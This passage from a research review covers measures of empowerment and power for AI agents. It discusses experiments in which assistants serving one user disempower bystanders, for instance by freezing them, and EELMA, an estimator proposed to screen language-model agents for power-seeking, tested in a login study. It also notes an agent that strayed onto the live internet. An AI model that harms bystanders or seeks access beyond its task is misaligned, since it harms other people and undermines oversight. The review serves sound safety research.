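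$$D_B = J_B(\pi_{\text{ref}}) - J_B(\pi_A)$$

where $J_B$ is the bystander's effective empowerment added up over a run, with later steps counting for less. The policy $\pi_A$ is the one the assistant has learned, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a reference policy for comparison. The assistant disempowers the bystander if $D_B$ is positive.

Whether an agent counts as disempowering another can depend on the choice of reference policy. Suppose A is the bystander in the switch example, tossing a coin to set its switch, and B is someone else's assistant. If the reference is that B always leaves its switch up, A has 1 bit of empowerment to lose. If the reference is that B acts at random, A starts with 0 bits, so nothing B does can count as disempowering it. Yang and colleagues use a random reference in their experiments and describe it as no assistance, although an assistant that moves objects at random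 is different from an absent one.

The theorem concerns actions that increase the user's empowerment and reduce the bystander's. If the assistant takes such actions more often than the reference policy does, and the resulting loss to the bystander exceeds any gains the bystander receives in other ways, then the assistant disempowers the bystander. This conclusion follows almost directly from the assumptions, because the theorem assumes a limit on all the bystander's other gains. It does make clear that opportunities to harm the bystander aren't enough, since the assistant also has to act on them.

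To see how often this happens, Yang and colleagues built Disempower-Grid, a set of small grid environments with walls and movable boxes. The user and bystander each walk towards a goal, receive a reward when they reach it, and then get a new goal elsewhere. The assistant's abilities vary by version. In the most limited version, it stands on the grid and can only push boxes next to it. In another, it can also pull them. In a third, it acts from outside the grid and can move any box, and in a fourth, it can also freeze the bystander for three steps.

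The assistant's training objective was either to maximise the user's empowerment or to help the user reach the goal inferred from the user's behaviour. Neither objective included the bystander. The table shows the percentage of 100 random layouts in which the assistant disempowered the bystander.

| What the assistant can do | Maximise user's empowerment | Help with inferred goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43 | 49 |
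| Push and pull nearby boxes | 56 | 61 |
| Move any box | 31 | 58 |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27 | 96 |

Yang and colleagues conclude from the range of 27 to 96 per cent that disempowerment is a general phenomenon. The comparison between objectives is stronger evidence than the rates. If the rates include every drop in empowerment, however small, as the definition does, an assistant that helped bystanders as often as it harmed them would score 50 per cent. The program that generated the layouts also started the user in an easily blocked spot with boxes next to it, so the rates apply to that kind of layout.

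The objective made a large difference for the two stronger assistants and no significant difference for the two weaker ones. When the assistant that pursued the user's goal could freeze the bystander, it did so whenever the bystander tried to move near the user. Yang and colleagues suggest that it treated the bystander's movements as noise that interfered with the goal. The assistant that maximised the user's empowerment had less reason to freeze anyone, because its calculation already assumed that the bystander moved at random.

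The assistant also caused harm by not acting. In one layout, the bystander started trapped in a corner, and the assistant learned to leave the box in place because freeing the bystander never helped the user. This probably counts as disempowerment only because the reference policy is an assistant that acts at random and so sometimes moves the box.

The program's method of estimating empowerment also limits the results. For each possible action, it runs many three-step simulations in which the agent takes that action first. After that, the agent acts at random, as the other agents do throughout. The program then calculates how much information the first action gives about the agent's final position. The definition instead uses all the agent's actions over the horizon and the assistant's actual policy. In the estimate, that policy matters only through the situations it has already created,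 such as a box left across a corridor. In the switch example, the program would give A 0 bits whatever B's policy was, because it would choose B's actions by coin toss.

Yang and colleagues also tried training the assistant to maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. In the 106 layouts where an assistant serving only the user had disempowered the bystander, this raised the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent and had no significant effect in the rest. It also increased the bystander's reward and reduced the user's reward. Yang and colleagues chose to weight the two equally. With more bystanders, the designer would have to choose a weight for each one and know what actions each can take.

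### Influence over other agents

The bystander experiments measure how one agent changes another's control over its own future. A researcher may instead want to know how much control one agent has over another. She can get this by leaving the definition of empowerment as it is but looking at the other agent's state:

$$\mathfrak{E}_{B \to A} = \max_{p(a_B)} I(A_B; S'_A)$$

Here $A_B$ is B's action and $S'_A$ is the later state of agent A. Christoph Salge and Daniel Polani call this kind of quantity *transfer empowerment* in their work on robots. In the switch example, B has 1 bit of transfer empowerment over A if B moves last, and 0 bits if A hides B's effect by tossing a coin.

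Transfer empowerment is the same whether B helps or harms A. It gives B 1 bit even when B always sends A to the worse room, while Li and Dennis's measure gives 0 in that case. But it also gives B 1 bit when A has no preference between the rooms, so it can't replace a measure based on what A obtains. In 2016, Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton combined the empowerment of two agents to create companion characters for games, and called this *coupled empowerment*. Shah and colleagues calculate sensitivities between pairs of agents that could also measure influence over others, but they leave this for future work.

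Other measures are based on the other agent's actions instead of the state it ends up in. Natasha Jaques and colleagues proposed one in 2019 as a training reward. Shah and colleagues describe it as rewarding each agent for its causal effect on others' actions, whether or not anyone benefits. The calculation compares the probabilities of B's actions after what A did with what they would have been after A's alternative actions. If A sets its switch up or down equally often and B copies the setting, A's influence on B is 1 bit.

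*Understanding Action Effects through Instrumental Empowerment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead credits an agent for making others' choices more certain. If B was equally likely to set its switch up or down and A's action makes it 90 per cent likely to choose up, B's entropy falls from 1 bit to 0.469 and A gets credit for 0.531 bits. The average credit over A's possible actions equals the mutual information between A's action and B's. But the measure can miss a large effect of a single action. If B was 90 per cent likely to choose up and A's action makes it 90 per cent likely to choose down, B's entropy stays the same and A gets no credit. To measure the influence of a single message, a researcher should therefore compare the probabilities of B's actions before and after it, not just the entropies.

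## Can empowerment be estimated from a language-model agent's text?

Researchers estimating a language-model agent's effective empowerment often have only the text that the agent read and wrote. Song and colleagues developed EELMA, which they describe as the first method for estimating effective empowerment directly from such text, and presented it at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. EELMA needs recordings of the agent's runs, but it doesn't need a list of goals or a description of how the environment works.

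EELMA began as a proposal to measure the power of language-model agents and detect power-seeking, according to *Scaling Empowerment Estimation of a Language Model Agent*, a page from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. The published paper mainly presents the estimate as a measure of general capability.

### Why counting fails on text

In a small environment with a fixed format, a researcher can estimate effective empowerment by counting how often each later state follows each combination of state and action. She turns the counts into probabilities, then calculates the mutual information between actions and later states.

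Counting fails when the same state is described in different words. Suppose an agent stands in a hall before two reliable doors and opens each half the time, so its effective empowerment is 1 bit. In each of 100 runs, a program describes the hall in a new sentence. The count then contains 100 different states, each visited once. Each state has only one recorded action and one resulting room, so within each state there is no uncertainty about the room, and the estimate is 0 bits.

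Counting can also produce an estimate that is far too high. Suppose the description of the hall is always the same, but the agent words its choice differently each time and the description of the room is always new. The counts then include 100 different actions, each followed by a different state. The action seems to determine which of the 100 states comes next, so the estimate is $\log_2 100$, or about 6.6 bits.

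### From trajectories to an estimate

EELMA replaces the counts with a neural network that learns which texts tend to follow which. The procedure has four steps:

1. Record many runs and draw triples from them. Each consists of a state, the action the agent took there, and a state a random number of steps later.
2. Convert each text into a list of numbers with an *embedding model*, a network trained to give texts with similar meanings similar lists. A small additional network compresses each list to 32 numbers.
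3. Train two scoring functions by contrastive learning, as Myers and colleagues did. Each must pick the real later state out of 256 candidates, most of them from other runs. One function receives the state and the action, the other only the state.
4. For each triple, subtract the second score from the first, and average the differences over all triples.

In symbols, the estimate is

$$\hat{\mathcal{E}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\phi(s,a)^\top \psi(s^+) - \phi(s)^\top \psi(s^+)\right]$$

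where $\phi$ and $\psi$ are networks that turn the embeddings into new lists of numbers. Each score multiplies two lists entry by entry and adds up the results, so it is high when the lists match.

The second score is necessary because the first reflects both what the agent did and where it was. Suppose there are four halls, each with two reliable doors to rooms of its own, and the agent visits all eight rooms equally often. Knowing the hall and the door identifies the room, which provides 3 bits of information. Knowing only the hall narrows the eight rooms to two, which provides 2 bits. The action accounts for the remaining 1 bit. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise notes that, for neural estimators in general, training on shuffled pairs doesn't yield empowerment, which requires a comparison with the outcomes possible from the current state.

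The researcher still has to decide which text counts as the state. Song and colleagues' prompts repeat the goal at every step, both in the Tower of Hanoi and on the web. If the state includes the goal, an agent that always takes the correct action scores 0, as in the door example; otherwise its score depends on how varied the goals are. For the web tests, Song and colleagues had language models write extra goals to make the recordings more diverse. They used the runs with these goals to estimate empowerment but not to calculate the average reward.

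### Errors, negative values and the batch size

Each of the two scoring functions comes with a guarantee. If $f$ is the score and there are $K$ candidates, then

$$I \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{e^{f(s^+)}}{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{f(s_j)}}\right]$$

where $I$ is the mutual information between the later state and what the function receives. Poor training can lower the right-hand side but can't raise it above the true value, apart from sampling error.

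The difference between two such bounds can be lower or higher than the true difference. In the example with four halls, the true values are 3 and 2 bits, so the true difference is 1 bit. If training reaches 2.7 bits for the first bound and the full 2 for the second, the estimate is 0.7, which is too low. If it reaches 2.9 and 1.6, the estimate is 1.3, which is too high. EELMA can therefore overestimate empowerment, unlike the decoder of Mohamed and Rezende, whose errors could only lower the estimate.

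The difference can be negative, for example if training reaches only 1.8 bits for the first bound and 2 for the second. Song and colleagues attribute their negative values to limited data and approximation error. The estimate is no longer a lower bound after the subtraction, although they describe it as one that lies below zero.

The subtraction can also leave an unknown constant in the estimate, as in the method of Myers and colleagues. Song and colleagues acknowledge this possible bias.

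The number of candidates also limits how large the bound can be. The real later state is one of the $K$ terms in the sum, so the fraction can't exceed $K$ and the bound can't exceed $\log_2 K$, which is 8 bits for 256 candidates. The published estimates are all below 1 bit, but each is the difference between two bounds, and the limit applies to both before the subtraction. Suppose a website is so large that the current page alone carries 10 bits of information about the later page, and the page and action together carry 11. Both bounds stop at 8 bits, so their difference is 0 instead of 1.

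EELMA subtracts the scores themselves, which can exceed the ceiling. But once a network picks the right candidate almost every time, further training hardly changes its scores, so they may be inaccurate. A larger batch helps, but each additional bit requires twice as many candidates. *Artificial Agency Program* (2026), a research agenda for curious agents, lists loose bounds of this kind among its limitations because they can make empowerment estimates hard to interpret.

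### Tests in a grid and the Tower of Hanoi

Song and colleagues first tested EELMA in two games small enough for counting. In the grid game, an agent running GPT-4o-mini tries to reach a randomly chosen square on a five-by-five board. In one version, immovable boxes confine it to two squares. In another, they leave a route open, and in a third, the agent can push the boxes. In the Tower of Hanoi, an agent running Claude 3.5 Sonnet moves four disks between three rods, one at a time, and may not put a larger disk on a smaller one. The disks have 81 possible arrangements, and the start and goal are random.

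Across states, EELMA's estimates had a rank correlation of between 0.80 and 0.94 with those from counting. The pattern also made sense, in that the confined agent had very little effective empowerment, the agent with an open route had more, and the agent that could push boxes had the most. In the Tower of Hanoi, arrangements with the disks spread over several rods scored higher than those with all the disks on one.

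The counts that Song and colleagues treat as ground truth come from recorded runs, not from the rules of the games. When a state has few visits, chance can look like control. If an agent visits a state twice, takes two different actions and ends up in two different places, counting gives 1 bit even if the outcomes were random. The high correlations show that EELMA reproduces the counts well, but not how close the counts are to the true values.

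In the next test, a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, paraphrased every observation in varied language. The table combines two sets of results, in bits. "Mean" is the average effective empowerment, and "error" is the typical (root-mean-square) error for a single state, measured against counting on the original format.

| Method and text | Grid: mean | Grid: error | Hanoi: mean | Hanoi: error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
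| Counting, fixed format | 0.134 | – | 0.295 | – |
| Counting, paraphrased | 0.011 | 0.302 | 0.082 | 0.438 |
| EELMA, fixed format | 0.149 | 0.056 | 0.223 | 0.158 |
| EELMA, paraphrased | 0.155 | 0.048 | 0.025 | 0.127 |

In the grid, paraphrasing reduced the counting estimate almost to zero but hardly affected EELMA's. The results for the Tower of Hanoi are contradictory. Judging by the errors, EELMA seems to have done slightly better on paraphrased text than on the original, but its mean estimate fell from 0.223 to 0.025 bits, below even the counting estimate.

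These two Hanoi results can't both be correct for the same estimates with the same weighting. If the average is wrong by 0.270 bits, the root-mean-square error over the same states must be at least 0.270 bits, but the reported error is 0.127. Both figures could be correct if they come from different runs or weight the states differently. Song and colleagues call EELMA robust to paraphrasing in their main text, but they write in an appendix that it handles paraphrasing only partially and that the Hanoi estimate degrades substantially. Until someone resolves the discrepancy, the appendix's conclusion is safer to rely on.

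The paraphrases also differed in difficulty. For the grid, the prompt required the rewriting model to keep the coordinates unchanged, so every sentence about a position still contained the same digits. The Hanoi paraphrases were less faithful. One described a stack of four disks as "the sequence 'quadruple', 'third', 'pair', and 'first'", and others called the disks rings or blocks. Some of the decline may therefore come from information lost in the rewriting, which no estimator could recover. But agents in a real simulation also describe things loosely, so the Hanoi test may be more realistic.

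The embedding model also affects accuracy. On the paraphrased grid, Song and colleagues compared three models and found typical errors of 0.034 to 0.054 bits, with the smallest model doing best. These errors are between a quarter and two-fifths of the grid's average effective empowerment, which was 0.134 bits. Leaving the embedding model unchanged during training doubled the error to 0.107 bits, while retraining all of it, or just its last two layers, made training collapse. LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged, worked best.

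Training the estimator takes fairly little compute, about four hours on one Nvidia A100 chip. Recording the agents can take more. With the largest open model, 1,600 runs of the grid game took about 24 hours on four such chips, and 800 runs of the Tower of Hanoi took about 12 hours.

### Asking a language model instead

Song and colleagues tested whether a language model could judge an agent's empowerment directly, which would remove the need to train an estimator. They gave Gemini 2.5 Flash a definition of empowerment and some statistics for each state, such as the number of visits, distinct actions and distinct next states, and asked it to rate each state from 0 to 10. They report that the ratings were 10 to 25 times too high, while EELMA's errors ranged from 0.7 to 28 per cent.

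This comparison is unfair because the ratings aren't in bits. The prompt reserves 9 and 10 for nearly complete control over outcomes. An agent that can reliably go through either of two doors has such control, so it should be rated 9 or 10, but its empowerment is 1 bit. The prompt also gives 3.25, 4.80 and 6.15 as examples of good scores, although the true averages in both games were below 0.3 bits. Finally, the prompt defines empowerment as a maximum over policies, but the ratings are compared with effective empowerment.

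It would be fairer to check whether the ratings put the states in the right order. Another option is to ask the model for probabilities, as *PromptNCE* (2026) does to estimate pointwise mutual information, the logarithm of how much more likely one thing becomes once another is known. In the door example, a researcher would ask how likely the agent is to enter room 1 if it opens door 1, and how likely it is to enter room 1 if its choice of door is unknown. The base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the first answer to the second is an estimate in bits, which she could compare directly with EELMA's.

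### What raises and lowers the estimate

Song and colleagues then changed the agents to see whether effective empowerment followed their performance. When they removed the instruction to reason before acting, the estimate fell from 0.19 to 0.01 bits in the grid and from 0.29 to 0.09 in the Tower of Hanoi. When they let the Hanoi agent remember its last three steps, the estimate rose from about 0.3 to 0.4 bits. Larger Qwen2.5 models scored higher than smaller ones, but the Gemma and Llama models showed no such pattern. Average reward changed along with the estimate in most of these comparisons.

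In harder versions of the games, which had more boxes or more disks, the agents' effective empowerment fell further below the maximum that Song and colleagues calculated with the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, and the reward fell too.

This agreement is likely in these games because a typical mistake is an invalid move, such as walking into a box or putting a large disk on a small one, which changes nothing. Mistakes therefore reduce both the agent's reward and its influence. EELMA gave invalid moves much lower scores than valid ones. In an environment where mistakes have varied effects, an agent that performs poorly could still have high effective empowerment.

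### Web browsing and customer service

In the WebArena benchmark, agents carry out tasks on copies of real websites. Song and colleagues used four of these copies: GitLab, where programmers share code; the forum Reddit; an online shop; and the shop's administration panel. The table shows EELMA's estimates in bits for three models, with the average discounted reward in brackets. Discounting makes a success count for less the more steps it takes.

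| Site | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitLab | 0.42 (0.032) | 0.51 (0.063) | 0.38 (0.035) |
| Reddit | 0.42 (0.015) | 0.71 (0.054) | 0.39 (0.032) |
| Shopping Admin | 0.36 (0.046) | 0.46 (0.069) | 0.36 (0.060) |
| Shopping | 0.50 (0.070) | 0.69 (0.066) | 0.55 (0.059) |

Song and colleagues report correlations of 0.83 to 0.94 between the estimate and the reward on the first three sites. Their notation suggests rank correlations, but the three models' results give values in that range only as linear correlations. The rank correlation is 1 in Shopping Admin and 0.5 in both GitLab and Reddit. On GitLab and Reddit, the linear correlation is high because GPT-4o is far ahead on both measures, but o3 had a higher reward than GPT-4o-mini despite a lower estimate. Three models are too few to support a general claim.

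The choice of discounted reward also matters. On Reddit, o3 completed 18 of 105 tasks and GPT-4o completed 15 of 106, yet o3 had the lowest empowerment estimate and GPT-4o the highest. Song and colleagues point out that o3 took more steps to succeed. Like discounted reward, effective empowerment gives more weight to the near future, so the two measures may agree partly because both penalise slow agents.

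In Shopping, the estimate showed no relation to the reward. Song and colleagues suggest that agents could easily reach the right pages but then had to reason about prices, which empowerment doesn't measure. This is plausible, as the estimates were high there. But there was also little difference in performance to predict, since the three models completed 29, 24 and 28 of 187 tasks.

A stricter test is whether EELMA outperforms simpler statistics. The next table shows rank correlations with discounted reward. The WebArena results cover four models, the fourth being Qwen2.5-32B, on four sites. The results for τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark where agents use tools and talk to customers, cover three sizes of Qwen2.5 in an airline and a retail setting.

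| Measure | WebArena (16 points) | τ-bench (6 points) |
|---|---|---|
| EELMA | 0.39 | 0.71 |
| Variety of states visited (entropy) | 0.16 | −0.71 |
| Variety of actions (entropy) | 0.09 | −0.54 |
| Share of states covered | −0.04 | −0.20 |
| Length of run | −0.12 | −0.54 |
| Share of visited states that are new | −0.38 | 0.60 |

EELMA has the highest correlation in both columns, but the evidence is weak. Even if the points were independent, chance alone would produce a correlation of at least 0.39 in either direction about one time in seven with 16 points, and the same is true of 0.71 with six points. In τ-bench, the share of new states has a correlation of 0.60, close to EELMA's 0.71. With only six points, swapping two neighbours in one of the rankings can change the correlation by more than this difference.

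On WebArena, Qwen2.5-32B left the test site for the open internet in 43 of its 106 Reddit runs, more than twice as often as any other model. More than half of these visits were to the real Reddit, probably because the model did not distinguish the test copy from the original. An agent that leaves has a large effect on which pages it sees next but can no longer complete its task, so leaving could raise effective empowerment without raising the reward. This isn't the main reason for the low overall correlation, because the correlation is only 0.43 for the other three models alone.

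A larger problem is that estimates from different sites aren't comparable. GPT-4o's estimated empowerment was 0.71 bits on Reddit and 0.46 in Shopping Admin, although it earned more reward in Shopping Admin. The sites differ in how many pages a click can lead to and how distinct those pages look, and both affect the estimate. Comparisons between agents are therefore more reliable within one environment than across several.

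τ-bench shows what happens when mistakes have varied effects. In the airline setting, the estimate rose with the reward, but in the retail setting the relation was inverted. All the models did very badly there, and the smaller ones produced a greater variety of invalid tool calls without completing more tasks. An invalid call can still determine what the agent reads next. If each kind of faulty call leads to a different error message, an outsider who knows the call can predict the message, and EELMA will count this as influence. Song and colleagues warn that the estimates need caution when performance is close to zero. *Artificial Agency Program* likewise expects empowerment and task reward to diverge often, for example when the agent sees only part of its situation.

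### Does the login study detect power?

The test closest to the project's original aim required agents to log in. WebArena normally logs agents in automatically, but Song and colleagues switched this off in Shopping Admin, so an agent had to find a username and password on another page and enter them before starting its task. GPT-4o with a memory of its previous step succeeded in 137 of 182 runs. Without the memory it failed in all 20 runs, and GPT-4o-mini failed in all 182.

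EELMA estimates how much a single action changes what is likely to happen next, compared with what the agent usually does in that state. Entering valid credentials averaged 0.268 bits per run and entering invalid ones averaged −0.094. The true value can't be negative, so the second estimate must contain some error, but the difference between the two is large compared with most others in the paper.

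Song and colleagues picked out the login attempts themselves, sorted them into valid and invalid, and compared the averages. This falls short of their claim, in a summary for general readers, that the method "automatically highlights moments when an agent gains unexpected access or influence". A monitor would have to find such moments among all the agent's actions, and its usefulness would depend on how many harmless actions score just as high.

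A high score also doesn't mean that the agent gained power. Suppose that in one run out of eight, an agent in a hall enters a cell it can never leave, and in the other seven it goes on to a room with many exits. Entering the cell scores $\log_2 8$, or 3 bits, because it makes a rare outcome certain. Going on to the other room scores 0.19 bits. Entering the cell therefore gets the higher score, even though the agent loses almost all its power. To measure power gained, a researcher would have to compare the empowerment of the states before and after the action. EELMA can estimate the empowerment of both states, but the login figures are scores for actions.

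The figures for separate fields are another reason for doubt. The table shows averages over individual actions, which differ slightly from the per-run averages.

| Entry | Valid (bits) | Invalid (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Username | 0.448 (458 entries) | 0.170 (22 entries) |
| Password | 0.210 (244 entries) | −0.152 (265 entries) |

A username alone gives no access, and Song and colleagues describe the password as more critical. They base this on the difference in score between valid and invalid entries, which is statistically significant only for passwords. But a valid username scored more than twice as high as a valid password.

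One possible explanation is that an action can predict the future without causing it, as A's switch did in the example where B already knew which room A wanted. An agent that types a valid username has probably found the credentials page and is about to enter the password too. EELMA uses recordings of what agents chose to do, so it can't separate the effect of an action from what the action reveals about the agent's plans.

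The study also doesn't show that the agent sought power. The agent's instructions included the address of the page with the credentials, and it couldn't do its assigned task without logging in, so gaining access was also progress on the task. To separate the two, a researcher could assign tasks that don't require the administration panel, leave the credentials available, and see whether agents log in anyway and whether EELMA gives these unnecessary logins a high score. Song and colleagues accept that high empowerment doesn't make an agent power-seeking, and suggest using the estimate as a preliminary screening tool.

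### Newer agents and later work

These tests used models from 2025 or earlier. On the web tasks, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and o3 each completed at most 18 per cent of the tasks on any site, so it is unknown how the estimate behaves for agents that usually succeed. Two agents that both reach almost every goal efficiently could get similar estimates even if one can handle much harder goals, because the variety of the assigned goals limits how much their actions can reveal.

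As of October 2026, no independent team appears to have replicated the results or applied EELMA to newer language models. *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration* (Garg, Myers and colleagues, 2026) adapted EELMA to tasks with continuous movements, as in robotics, as a baseline for a new method. Garg and colleagues report that neither EELMA nor the other existing estimators worked well on these tasks when trained only on previously recorded data. This is weak evidence about EELMA's accuracy on text, because they wanted to estimate the maximum empowerment, while EELMA estimates how much influence the recorded agent actually exercised.

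Their own method might let researchers get closer to the maximum without new runs. It trains a policy with a fixed number of "skills", which are different ways of behaving. It uses single recorded steps to learn where each skill would lead, even if no recorded run followed that whole path. For example, if one run goes from the hall to a landing and another goes from the landing to a room, the method can infer that the room is reachable from the hall. It then adjusts the skills to make the later states they lead to as easy to tell apart as possible. The estimate is the mutual information between the skill and the later state.

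This would help with an agent that always opens the left door, whose effective empowerment is 0 although it could open either. But the recordings must contain the missing steps. If nobody opened the right door, they provide no evidence about what lies behind it. The method also represents actions as lists of numbers with a little random noise added, which suits a robot's movements better than messages or tool calls.

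Song and colleagues measured every agent on its own. The customers in τ-bench respond to the agent, but the estimate treats them as part of the environment and doesn't measure the agent's influence over them. Song and colleagues list as a limitation that empowerment doesn't capture influence over other agents' beliefs, decisions and actions. They also note that more options don't always bring more power. In a salary negotiation, for example, one strong job offer can be worth more than several poor ones.

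## Can option value be estimated by giving a language-model agent many goals?

Unlike empowerment, POWER can distinguish one strong job offer from several poor ones. But calculating POWER requires an optimal policy for every sampled goal, and nobody can compute such a policy for an environment where agents act by writing free text.

A researcher can, however, give the agent a goal and measure how well it achieves it. Two definitions of power use this approach, replacing the optimal policy with the agent's actual behavior when given a goal. They are a variant of POWER and goal-attainment power, which is a logarithmic count of the goals an agent can reach, weighted by how reliably it reaches them.

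### POWER for agents that do not act optimally

Anyone who buys a lottery ticket could have picked the winning number, so there is a policy under which they win. It would still be odd to say that they have the power to win. Turner and colleagues use this example in an appendix to introduce a function, pol, which takes a goal and returns the policy that the agent would follow for it, informally the best one it knows. In a form equivalent to theirs, the variant is

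$$\text{POWER}^{\text{pol}}_{\mathcal{D}}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[V_R^{\text{pol}(R,\gamma)}(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right]$$

The variant changes only the value function in the original formula, keeping the distribution over goals, the discounting and the scale from 0 to 1. It can never exceed POWER, and it equals POWER if the agent acts optimally for every goal. For a language-model agent, pol(*R*) is the model with the goal *R* in its prompt.

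However, the ranking of states can change. In an example by Turner and colleagues, the left side of a fork offers two rooms that are easy to reach. The right side offers three, but two of them are each behind a single door, while an astronomical number of other doors all lead to the third. With uniformly distributed rewards, POWER at high discount factors is 2/3 on the left and 3/4 on the right. An agent that has never found the two single doors still gets 2/3 on the left but only 1/2 on the right.

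Adding an option can lower an agent's score on the variant. Suppose an agent facing two doors picks the better room 90 per cent of the time, which gives it a score of 0.63. With a third door, it picks the best room only 60 per cent of the time and each of the others 20 per cent. Its score falls to 0.60, while POWER rises from 0.67 to 0.75. This result is reasonable for measuring what this particular agent can achieve, but it means that the variant measures competence and position together.

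### Goals instead of rewards

Random rewards are hard to put into a prompt because they assign a random number to every possible situation. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, use simpler goals, which an agent either attains or doesn't. Each goal $g$ is a set of states. For example, a researcher can tell an agent to get at least 50 dollars, and $g$ is then the set of all states in which the agent holds that much.

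Heitzig and Potham want AI systems to preserve the power of the people around them, so their measure needs a model of how people behave. The 2025 version specifies this model in detail, including people's habits, errors and cautious expectations about the AI. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) leaves the choice of model open and derives most of the formula from axioms. A researcher studying a language-model agent doesn't need a model of its behavior, because she can run the agent.

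The agent's *capability* for a goal follows a recursion:

$$C_g(s) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s \text{ is in } g \\ 0 & \text{if the run ends in } s \text{ without } g \\ \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[C_g(s')\right] & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The average in the last line is taken with the agent pursuing $g$ and the others behaving as they usually do, whatever their own goals are. Capability is therefore the probability of attaining the goal, discounted for delay. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a goal that the agent is certain to reach in three steps scores 0.73. The discount accounts for the chance that a goal loses its relevance before the agent reaches it, so only a goal that already holds scores 1.

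Goal-attainment power then combines the capabilities for all the goals under consideration:

$$I(s) = \log_2 \sum_g C_g(s)^{\zeta}$$

An agent that can attain any one of $k$ goals immediately and with certainty has $\log_2 k$ bits of power. The exponent $\zeta$ (zeta) must be greater than 1, and Heitzig and Potham recommend 2.

Suppose a trader in a simulation has three goals: owning a shop, earning 50 dollars and joining an alliance. It already owns a shop, so its capability for that goal is 1, and its capability for each of the others is 0.9. Its power is $\log_2(1 + 0.81 + 0.81)$, or 1.39 bits. Another agent then spreads a rumour that lowers the last two capabilities to 0.5. The trader can still attain all three goals, but its power falls to 0.58 bits. The difference, about 0.8 bits, is one way to express the other agent's power over the trader. Heitzig and Potham leave this kind of influence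 to future work.

### The axioms and the exponent

The axioms for capability allow several formulas, and Heitzig and Potham say they chose the simplest. Their axioms for combining the goals are more restrictive.

| Requirement | Consequence |
|---|---|
| The names of goals don't matter, and a goal with equal capability in two states doesn't affect which ranks higher | Power depends on a sum with one term per goal |
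| Adding an unreachable goal changes nothing | Such a goal contributes 0 |
| Shifting capability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one increases power | The terms grow faster than capability does |
| Discounting all capabilities equally preserves rankings | Each term is a power of capability, with $\zeta > 1$ |
| Power adds up across two unrelated environments | The formula takes a logarithm |

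The requirement about shifting capability is the most debatable. It implies that an agent certain to attain one goal and unable to attain another has more power (0 bits) than an agent that attains each goal half the time (−1 bit with $\zeta = 2$). Yet an agent that didn't know which of the two goals it would be given would succeed half the time in either position.

Heitzig and Potham choose $\zeta = 2$ mainly for symmetry. Suppose each of $k$ outcomes is a goal. An agent that fully controls the outcome has $\log_2 k$ bits of power, and an agent facing one fixed outcome has none. If chance picks among the outcomes with equal probability whatever the agent does, they want power to be as far below zero as full control is above it, which requires $\zeta = 2$. This convention can decide how agents rank. An agent certain to achieve either of two goals ranks above an agent with a capability of 0.65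 for each of four goals if $\zeta = 2$ (1 bit against 0.76), but below it if $\zeta = 1.5$ (1 bit against 1.07). Researchers should therefore report results for more than one value of $\zeta$.

### Goal-attainment power compared with empowerment

Heitzig and Potham prove that goal-attainment power is at least as high as empowerment for a single choice if every outcome is a goal, the agent always takes the best action, and $\zeta = 1$. For a choice between two doors with a 10 per cent error rate, goal-attainment power is 0.85 bits and empowerment is 0.53 bits. With $\zeta = 2$, goal-attainment power falls to 0.70 bits. When $\zeta$ is greater than 1, the theorem guarantees only that goal-attainment power is at least as high as a version of empowerment with a penalty for unpredictable outcomes.

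The guarantee no longer holds once the agent makes mistakes. Suppose an agent is eleven times as likely to choose the right option as any particular wrong one, and each option leads to a different goal. With ten options, it succeeds 55 per cent of the time and scores 1.60 bits. With a hundred, it succeeds 10 per cent of the time and scores 0 bits, while its empowerment is 6.64 bits. A formula that Heitzig and Potham derive gives ten as the best number of options for this agent. The example may matter for language-model agents with long lists of tools, although nobody has shown that their errors follow this pattern.

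Ruiz-Serra and colleagues connect the two measures through the mutual information between an agent's goal and the course of events. If the agent reliably attains its goals, and no course of events satisfies two of them, an observer can usually infer the goal from what happens. High goal-attainment power therefore guarantees a minimum amount of mutual information. High mutual information doesn't guarantee high power, because an agent that always goes to the left door when its goal is the right one, and vice versa, reveals its goal as clearly as an agent that chooses correctly, but never attains it.

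### Combining the power of several agents

For a group, Heitzig and Potham combine individual power with the formula

$$P = -\log_2 \sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h}$$

where $h$ runs over the members of the group and $\xi$ (xi) controls how much weight the least powerful receive. With $\xi = 1$, two agents with 1 bit each have a combined 0 bits. If one of them loses its bit, the total stays below 0 however much power the other gains. This suits an AI system that should not concentrate power in a few hands. It is a value judgement, though, and a researcher who wants to find out whether power is becoming concentrated should look at the individual figures.

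### A design for language-model agents

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a direct estimate of POWER or goal-attainment power for a language-model agent. Heitzig and Potham's 2025 paper includes algorithms, but they require a model of the environment. The 2026 paper announces a companion paper on estimating the measures at scale, which does not seem to be out yet.

Some existing work comes close to measuring the variant of POWER. Song and colleagues averaged agents' discounted rewards over many web tasks, but their single figure per site doesn't show which situations give an agent more power. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared an agent in a grid with optimal policies. The agent's performance depended on task difficulty, but held up under transformations of the grid that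 didn't make the task harder. A researcher could calculate both POWER and its variant in a grid like this to find how much of a position's potential the agent fails to use.

In an open-ended simulation, she could estimate the variant and goal-attainment power by sampling goals. The following procedure is an untested proposal:

1. Save a checkpoint of the simulation.
2. Write a list of goals that a program can test, such as "hold at least 50 dollars by round 20" or "belong to the largest alliance".
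3. For each goal, restart from the checkpoint several times. Put the goal into one agent's prompt, and leave its memories and all the other agents as they were.
4. Let a program record whether and when the agent attains the goal. A success after $t$ rounds scores $\gamma^t$ and a failure scores 0.
5. Average the scores for each goal to estimate its capability, then combine the capabilities.

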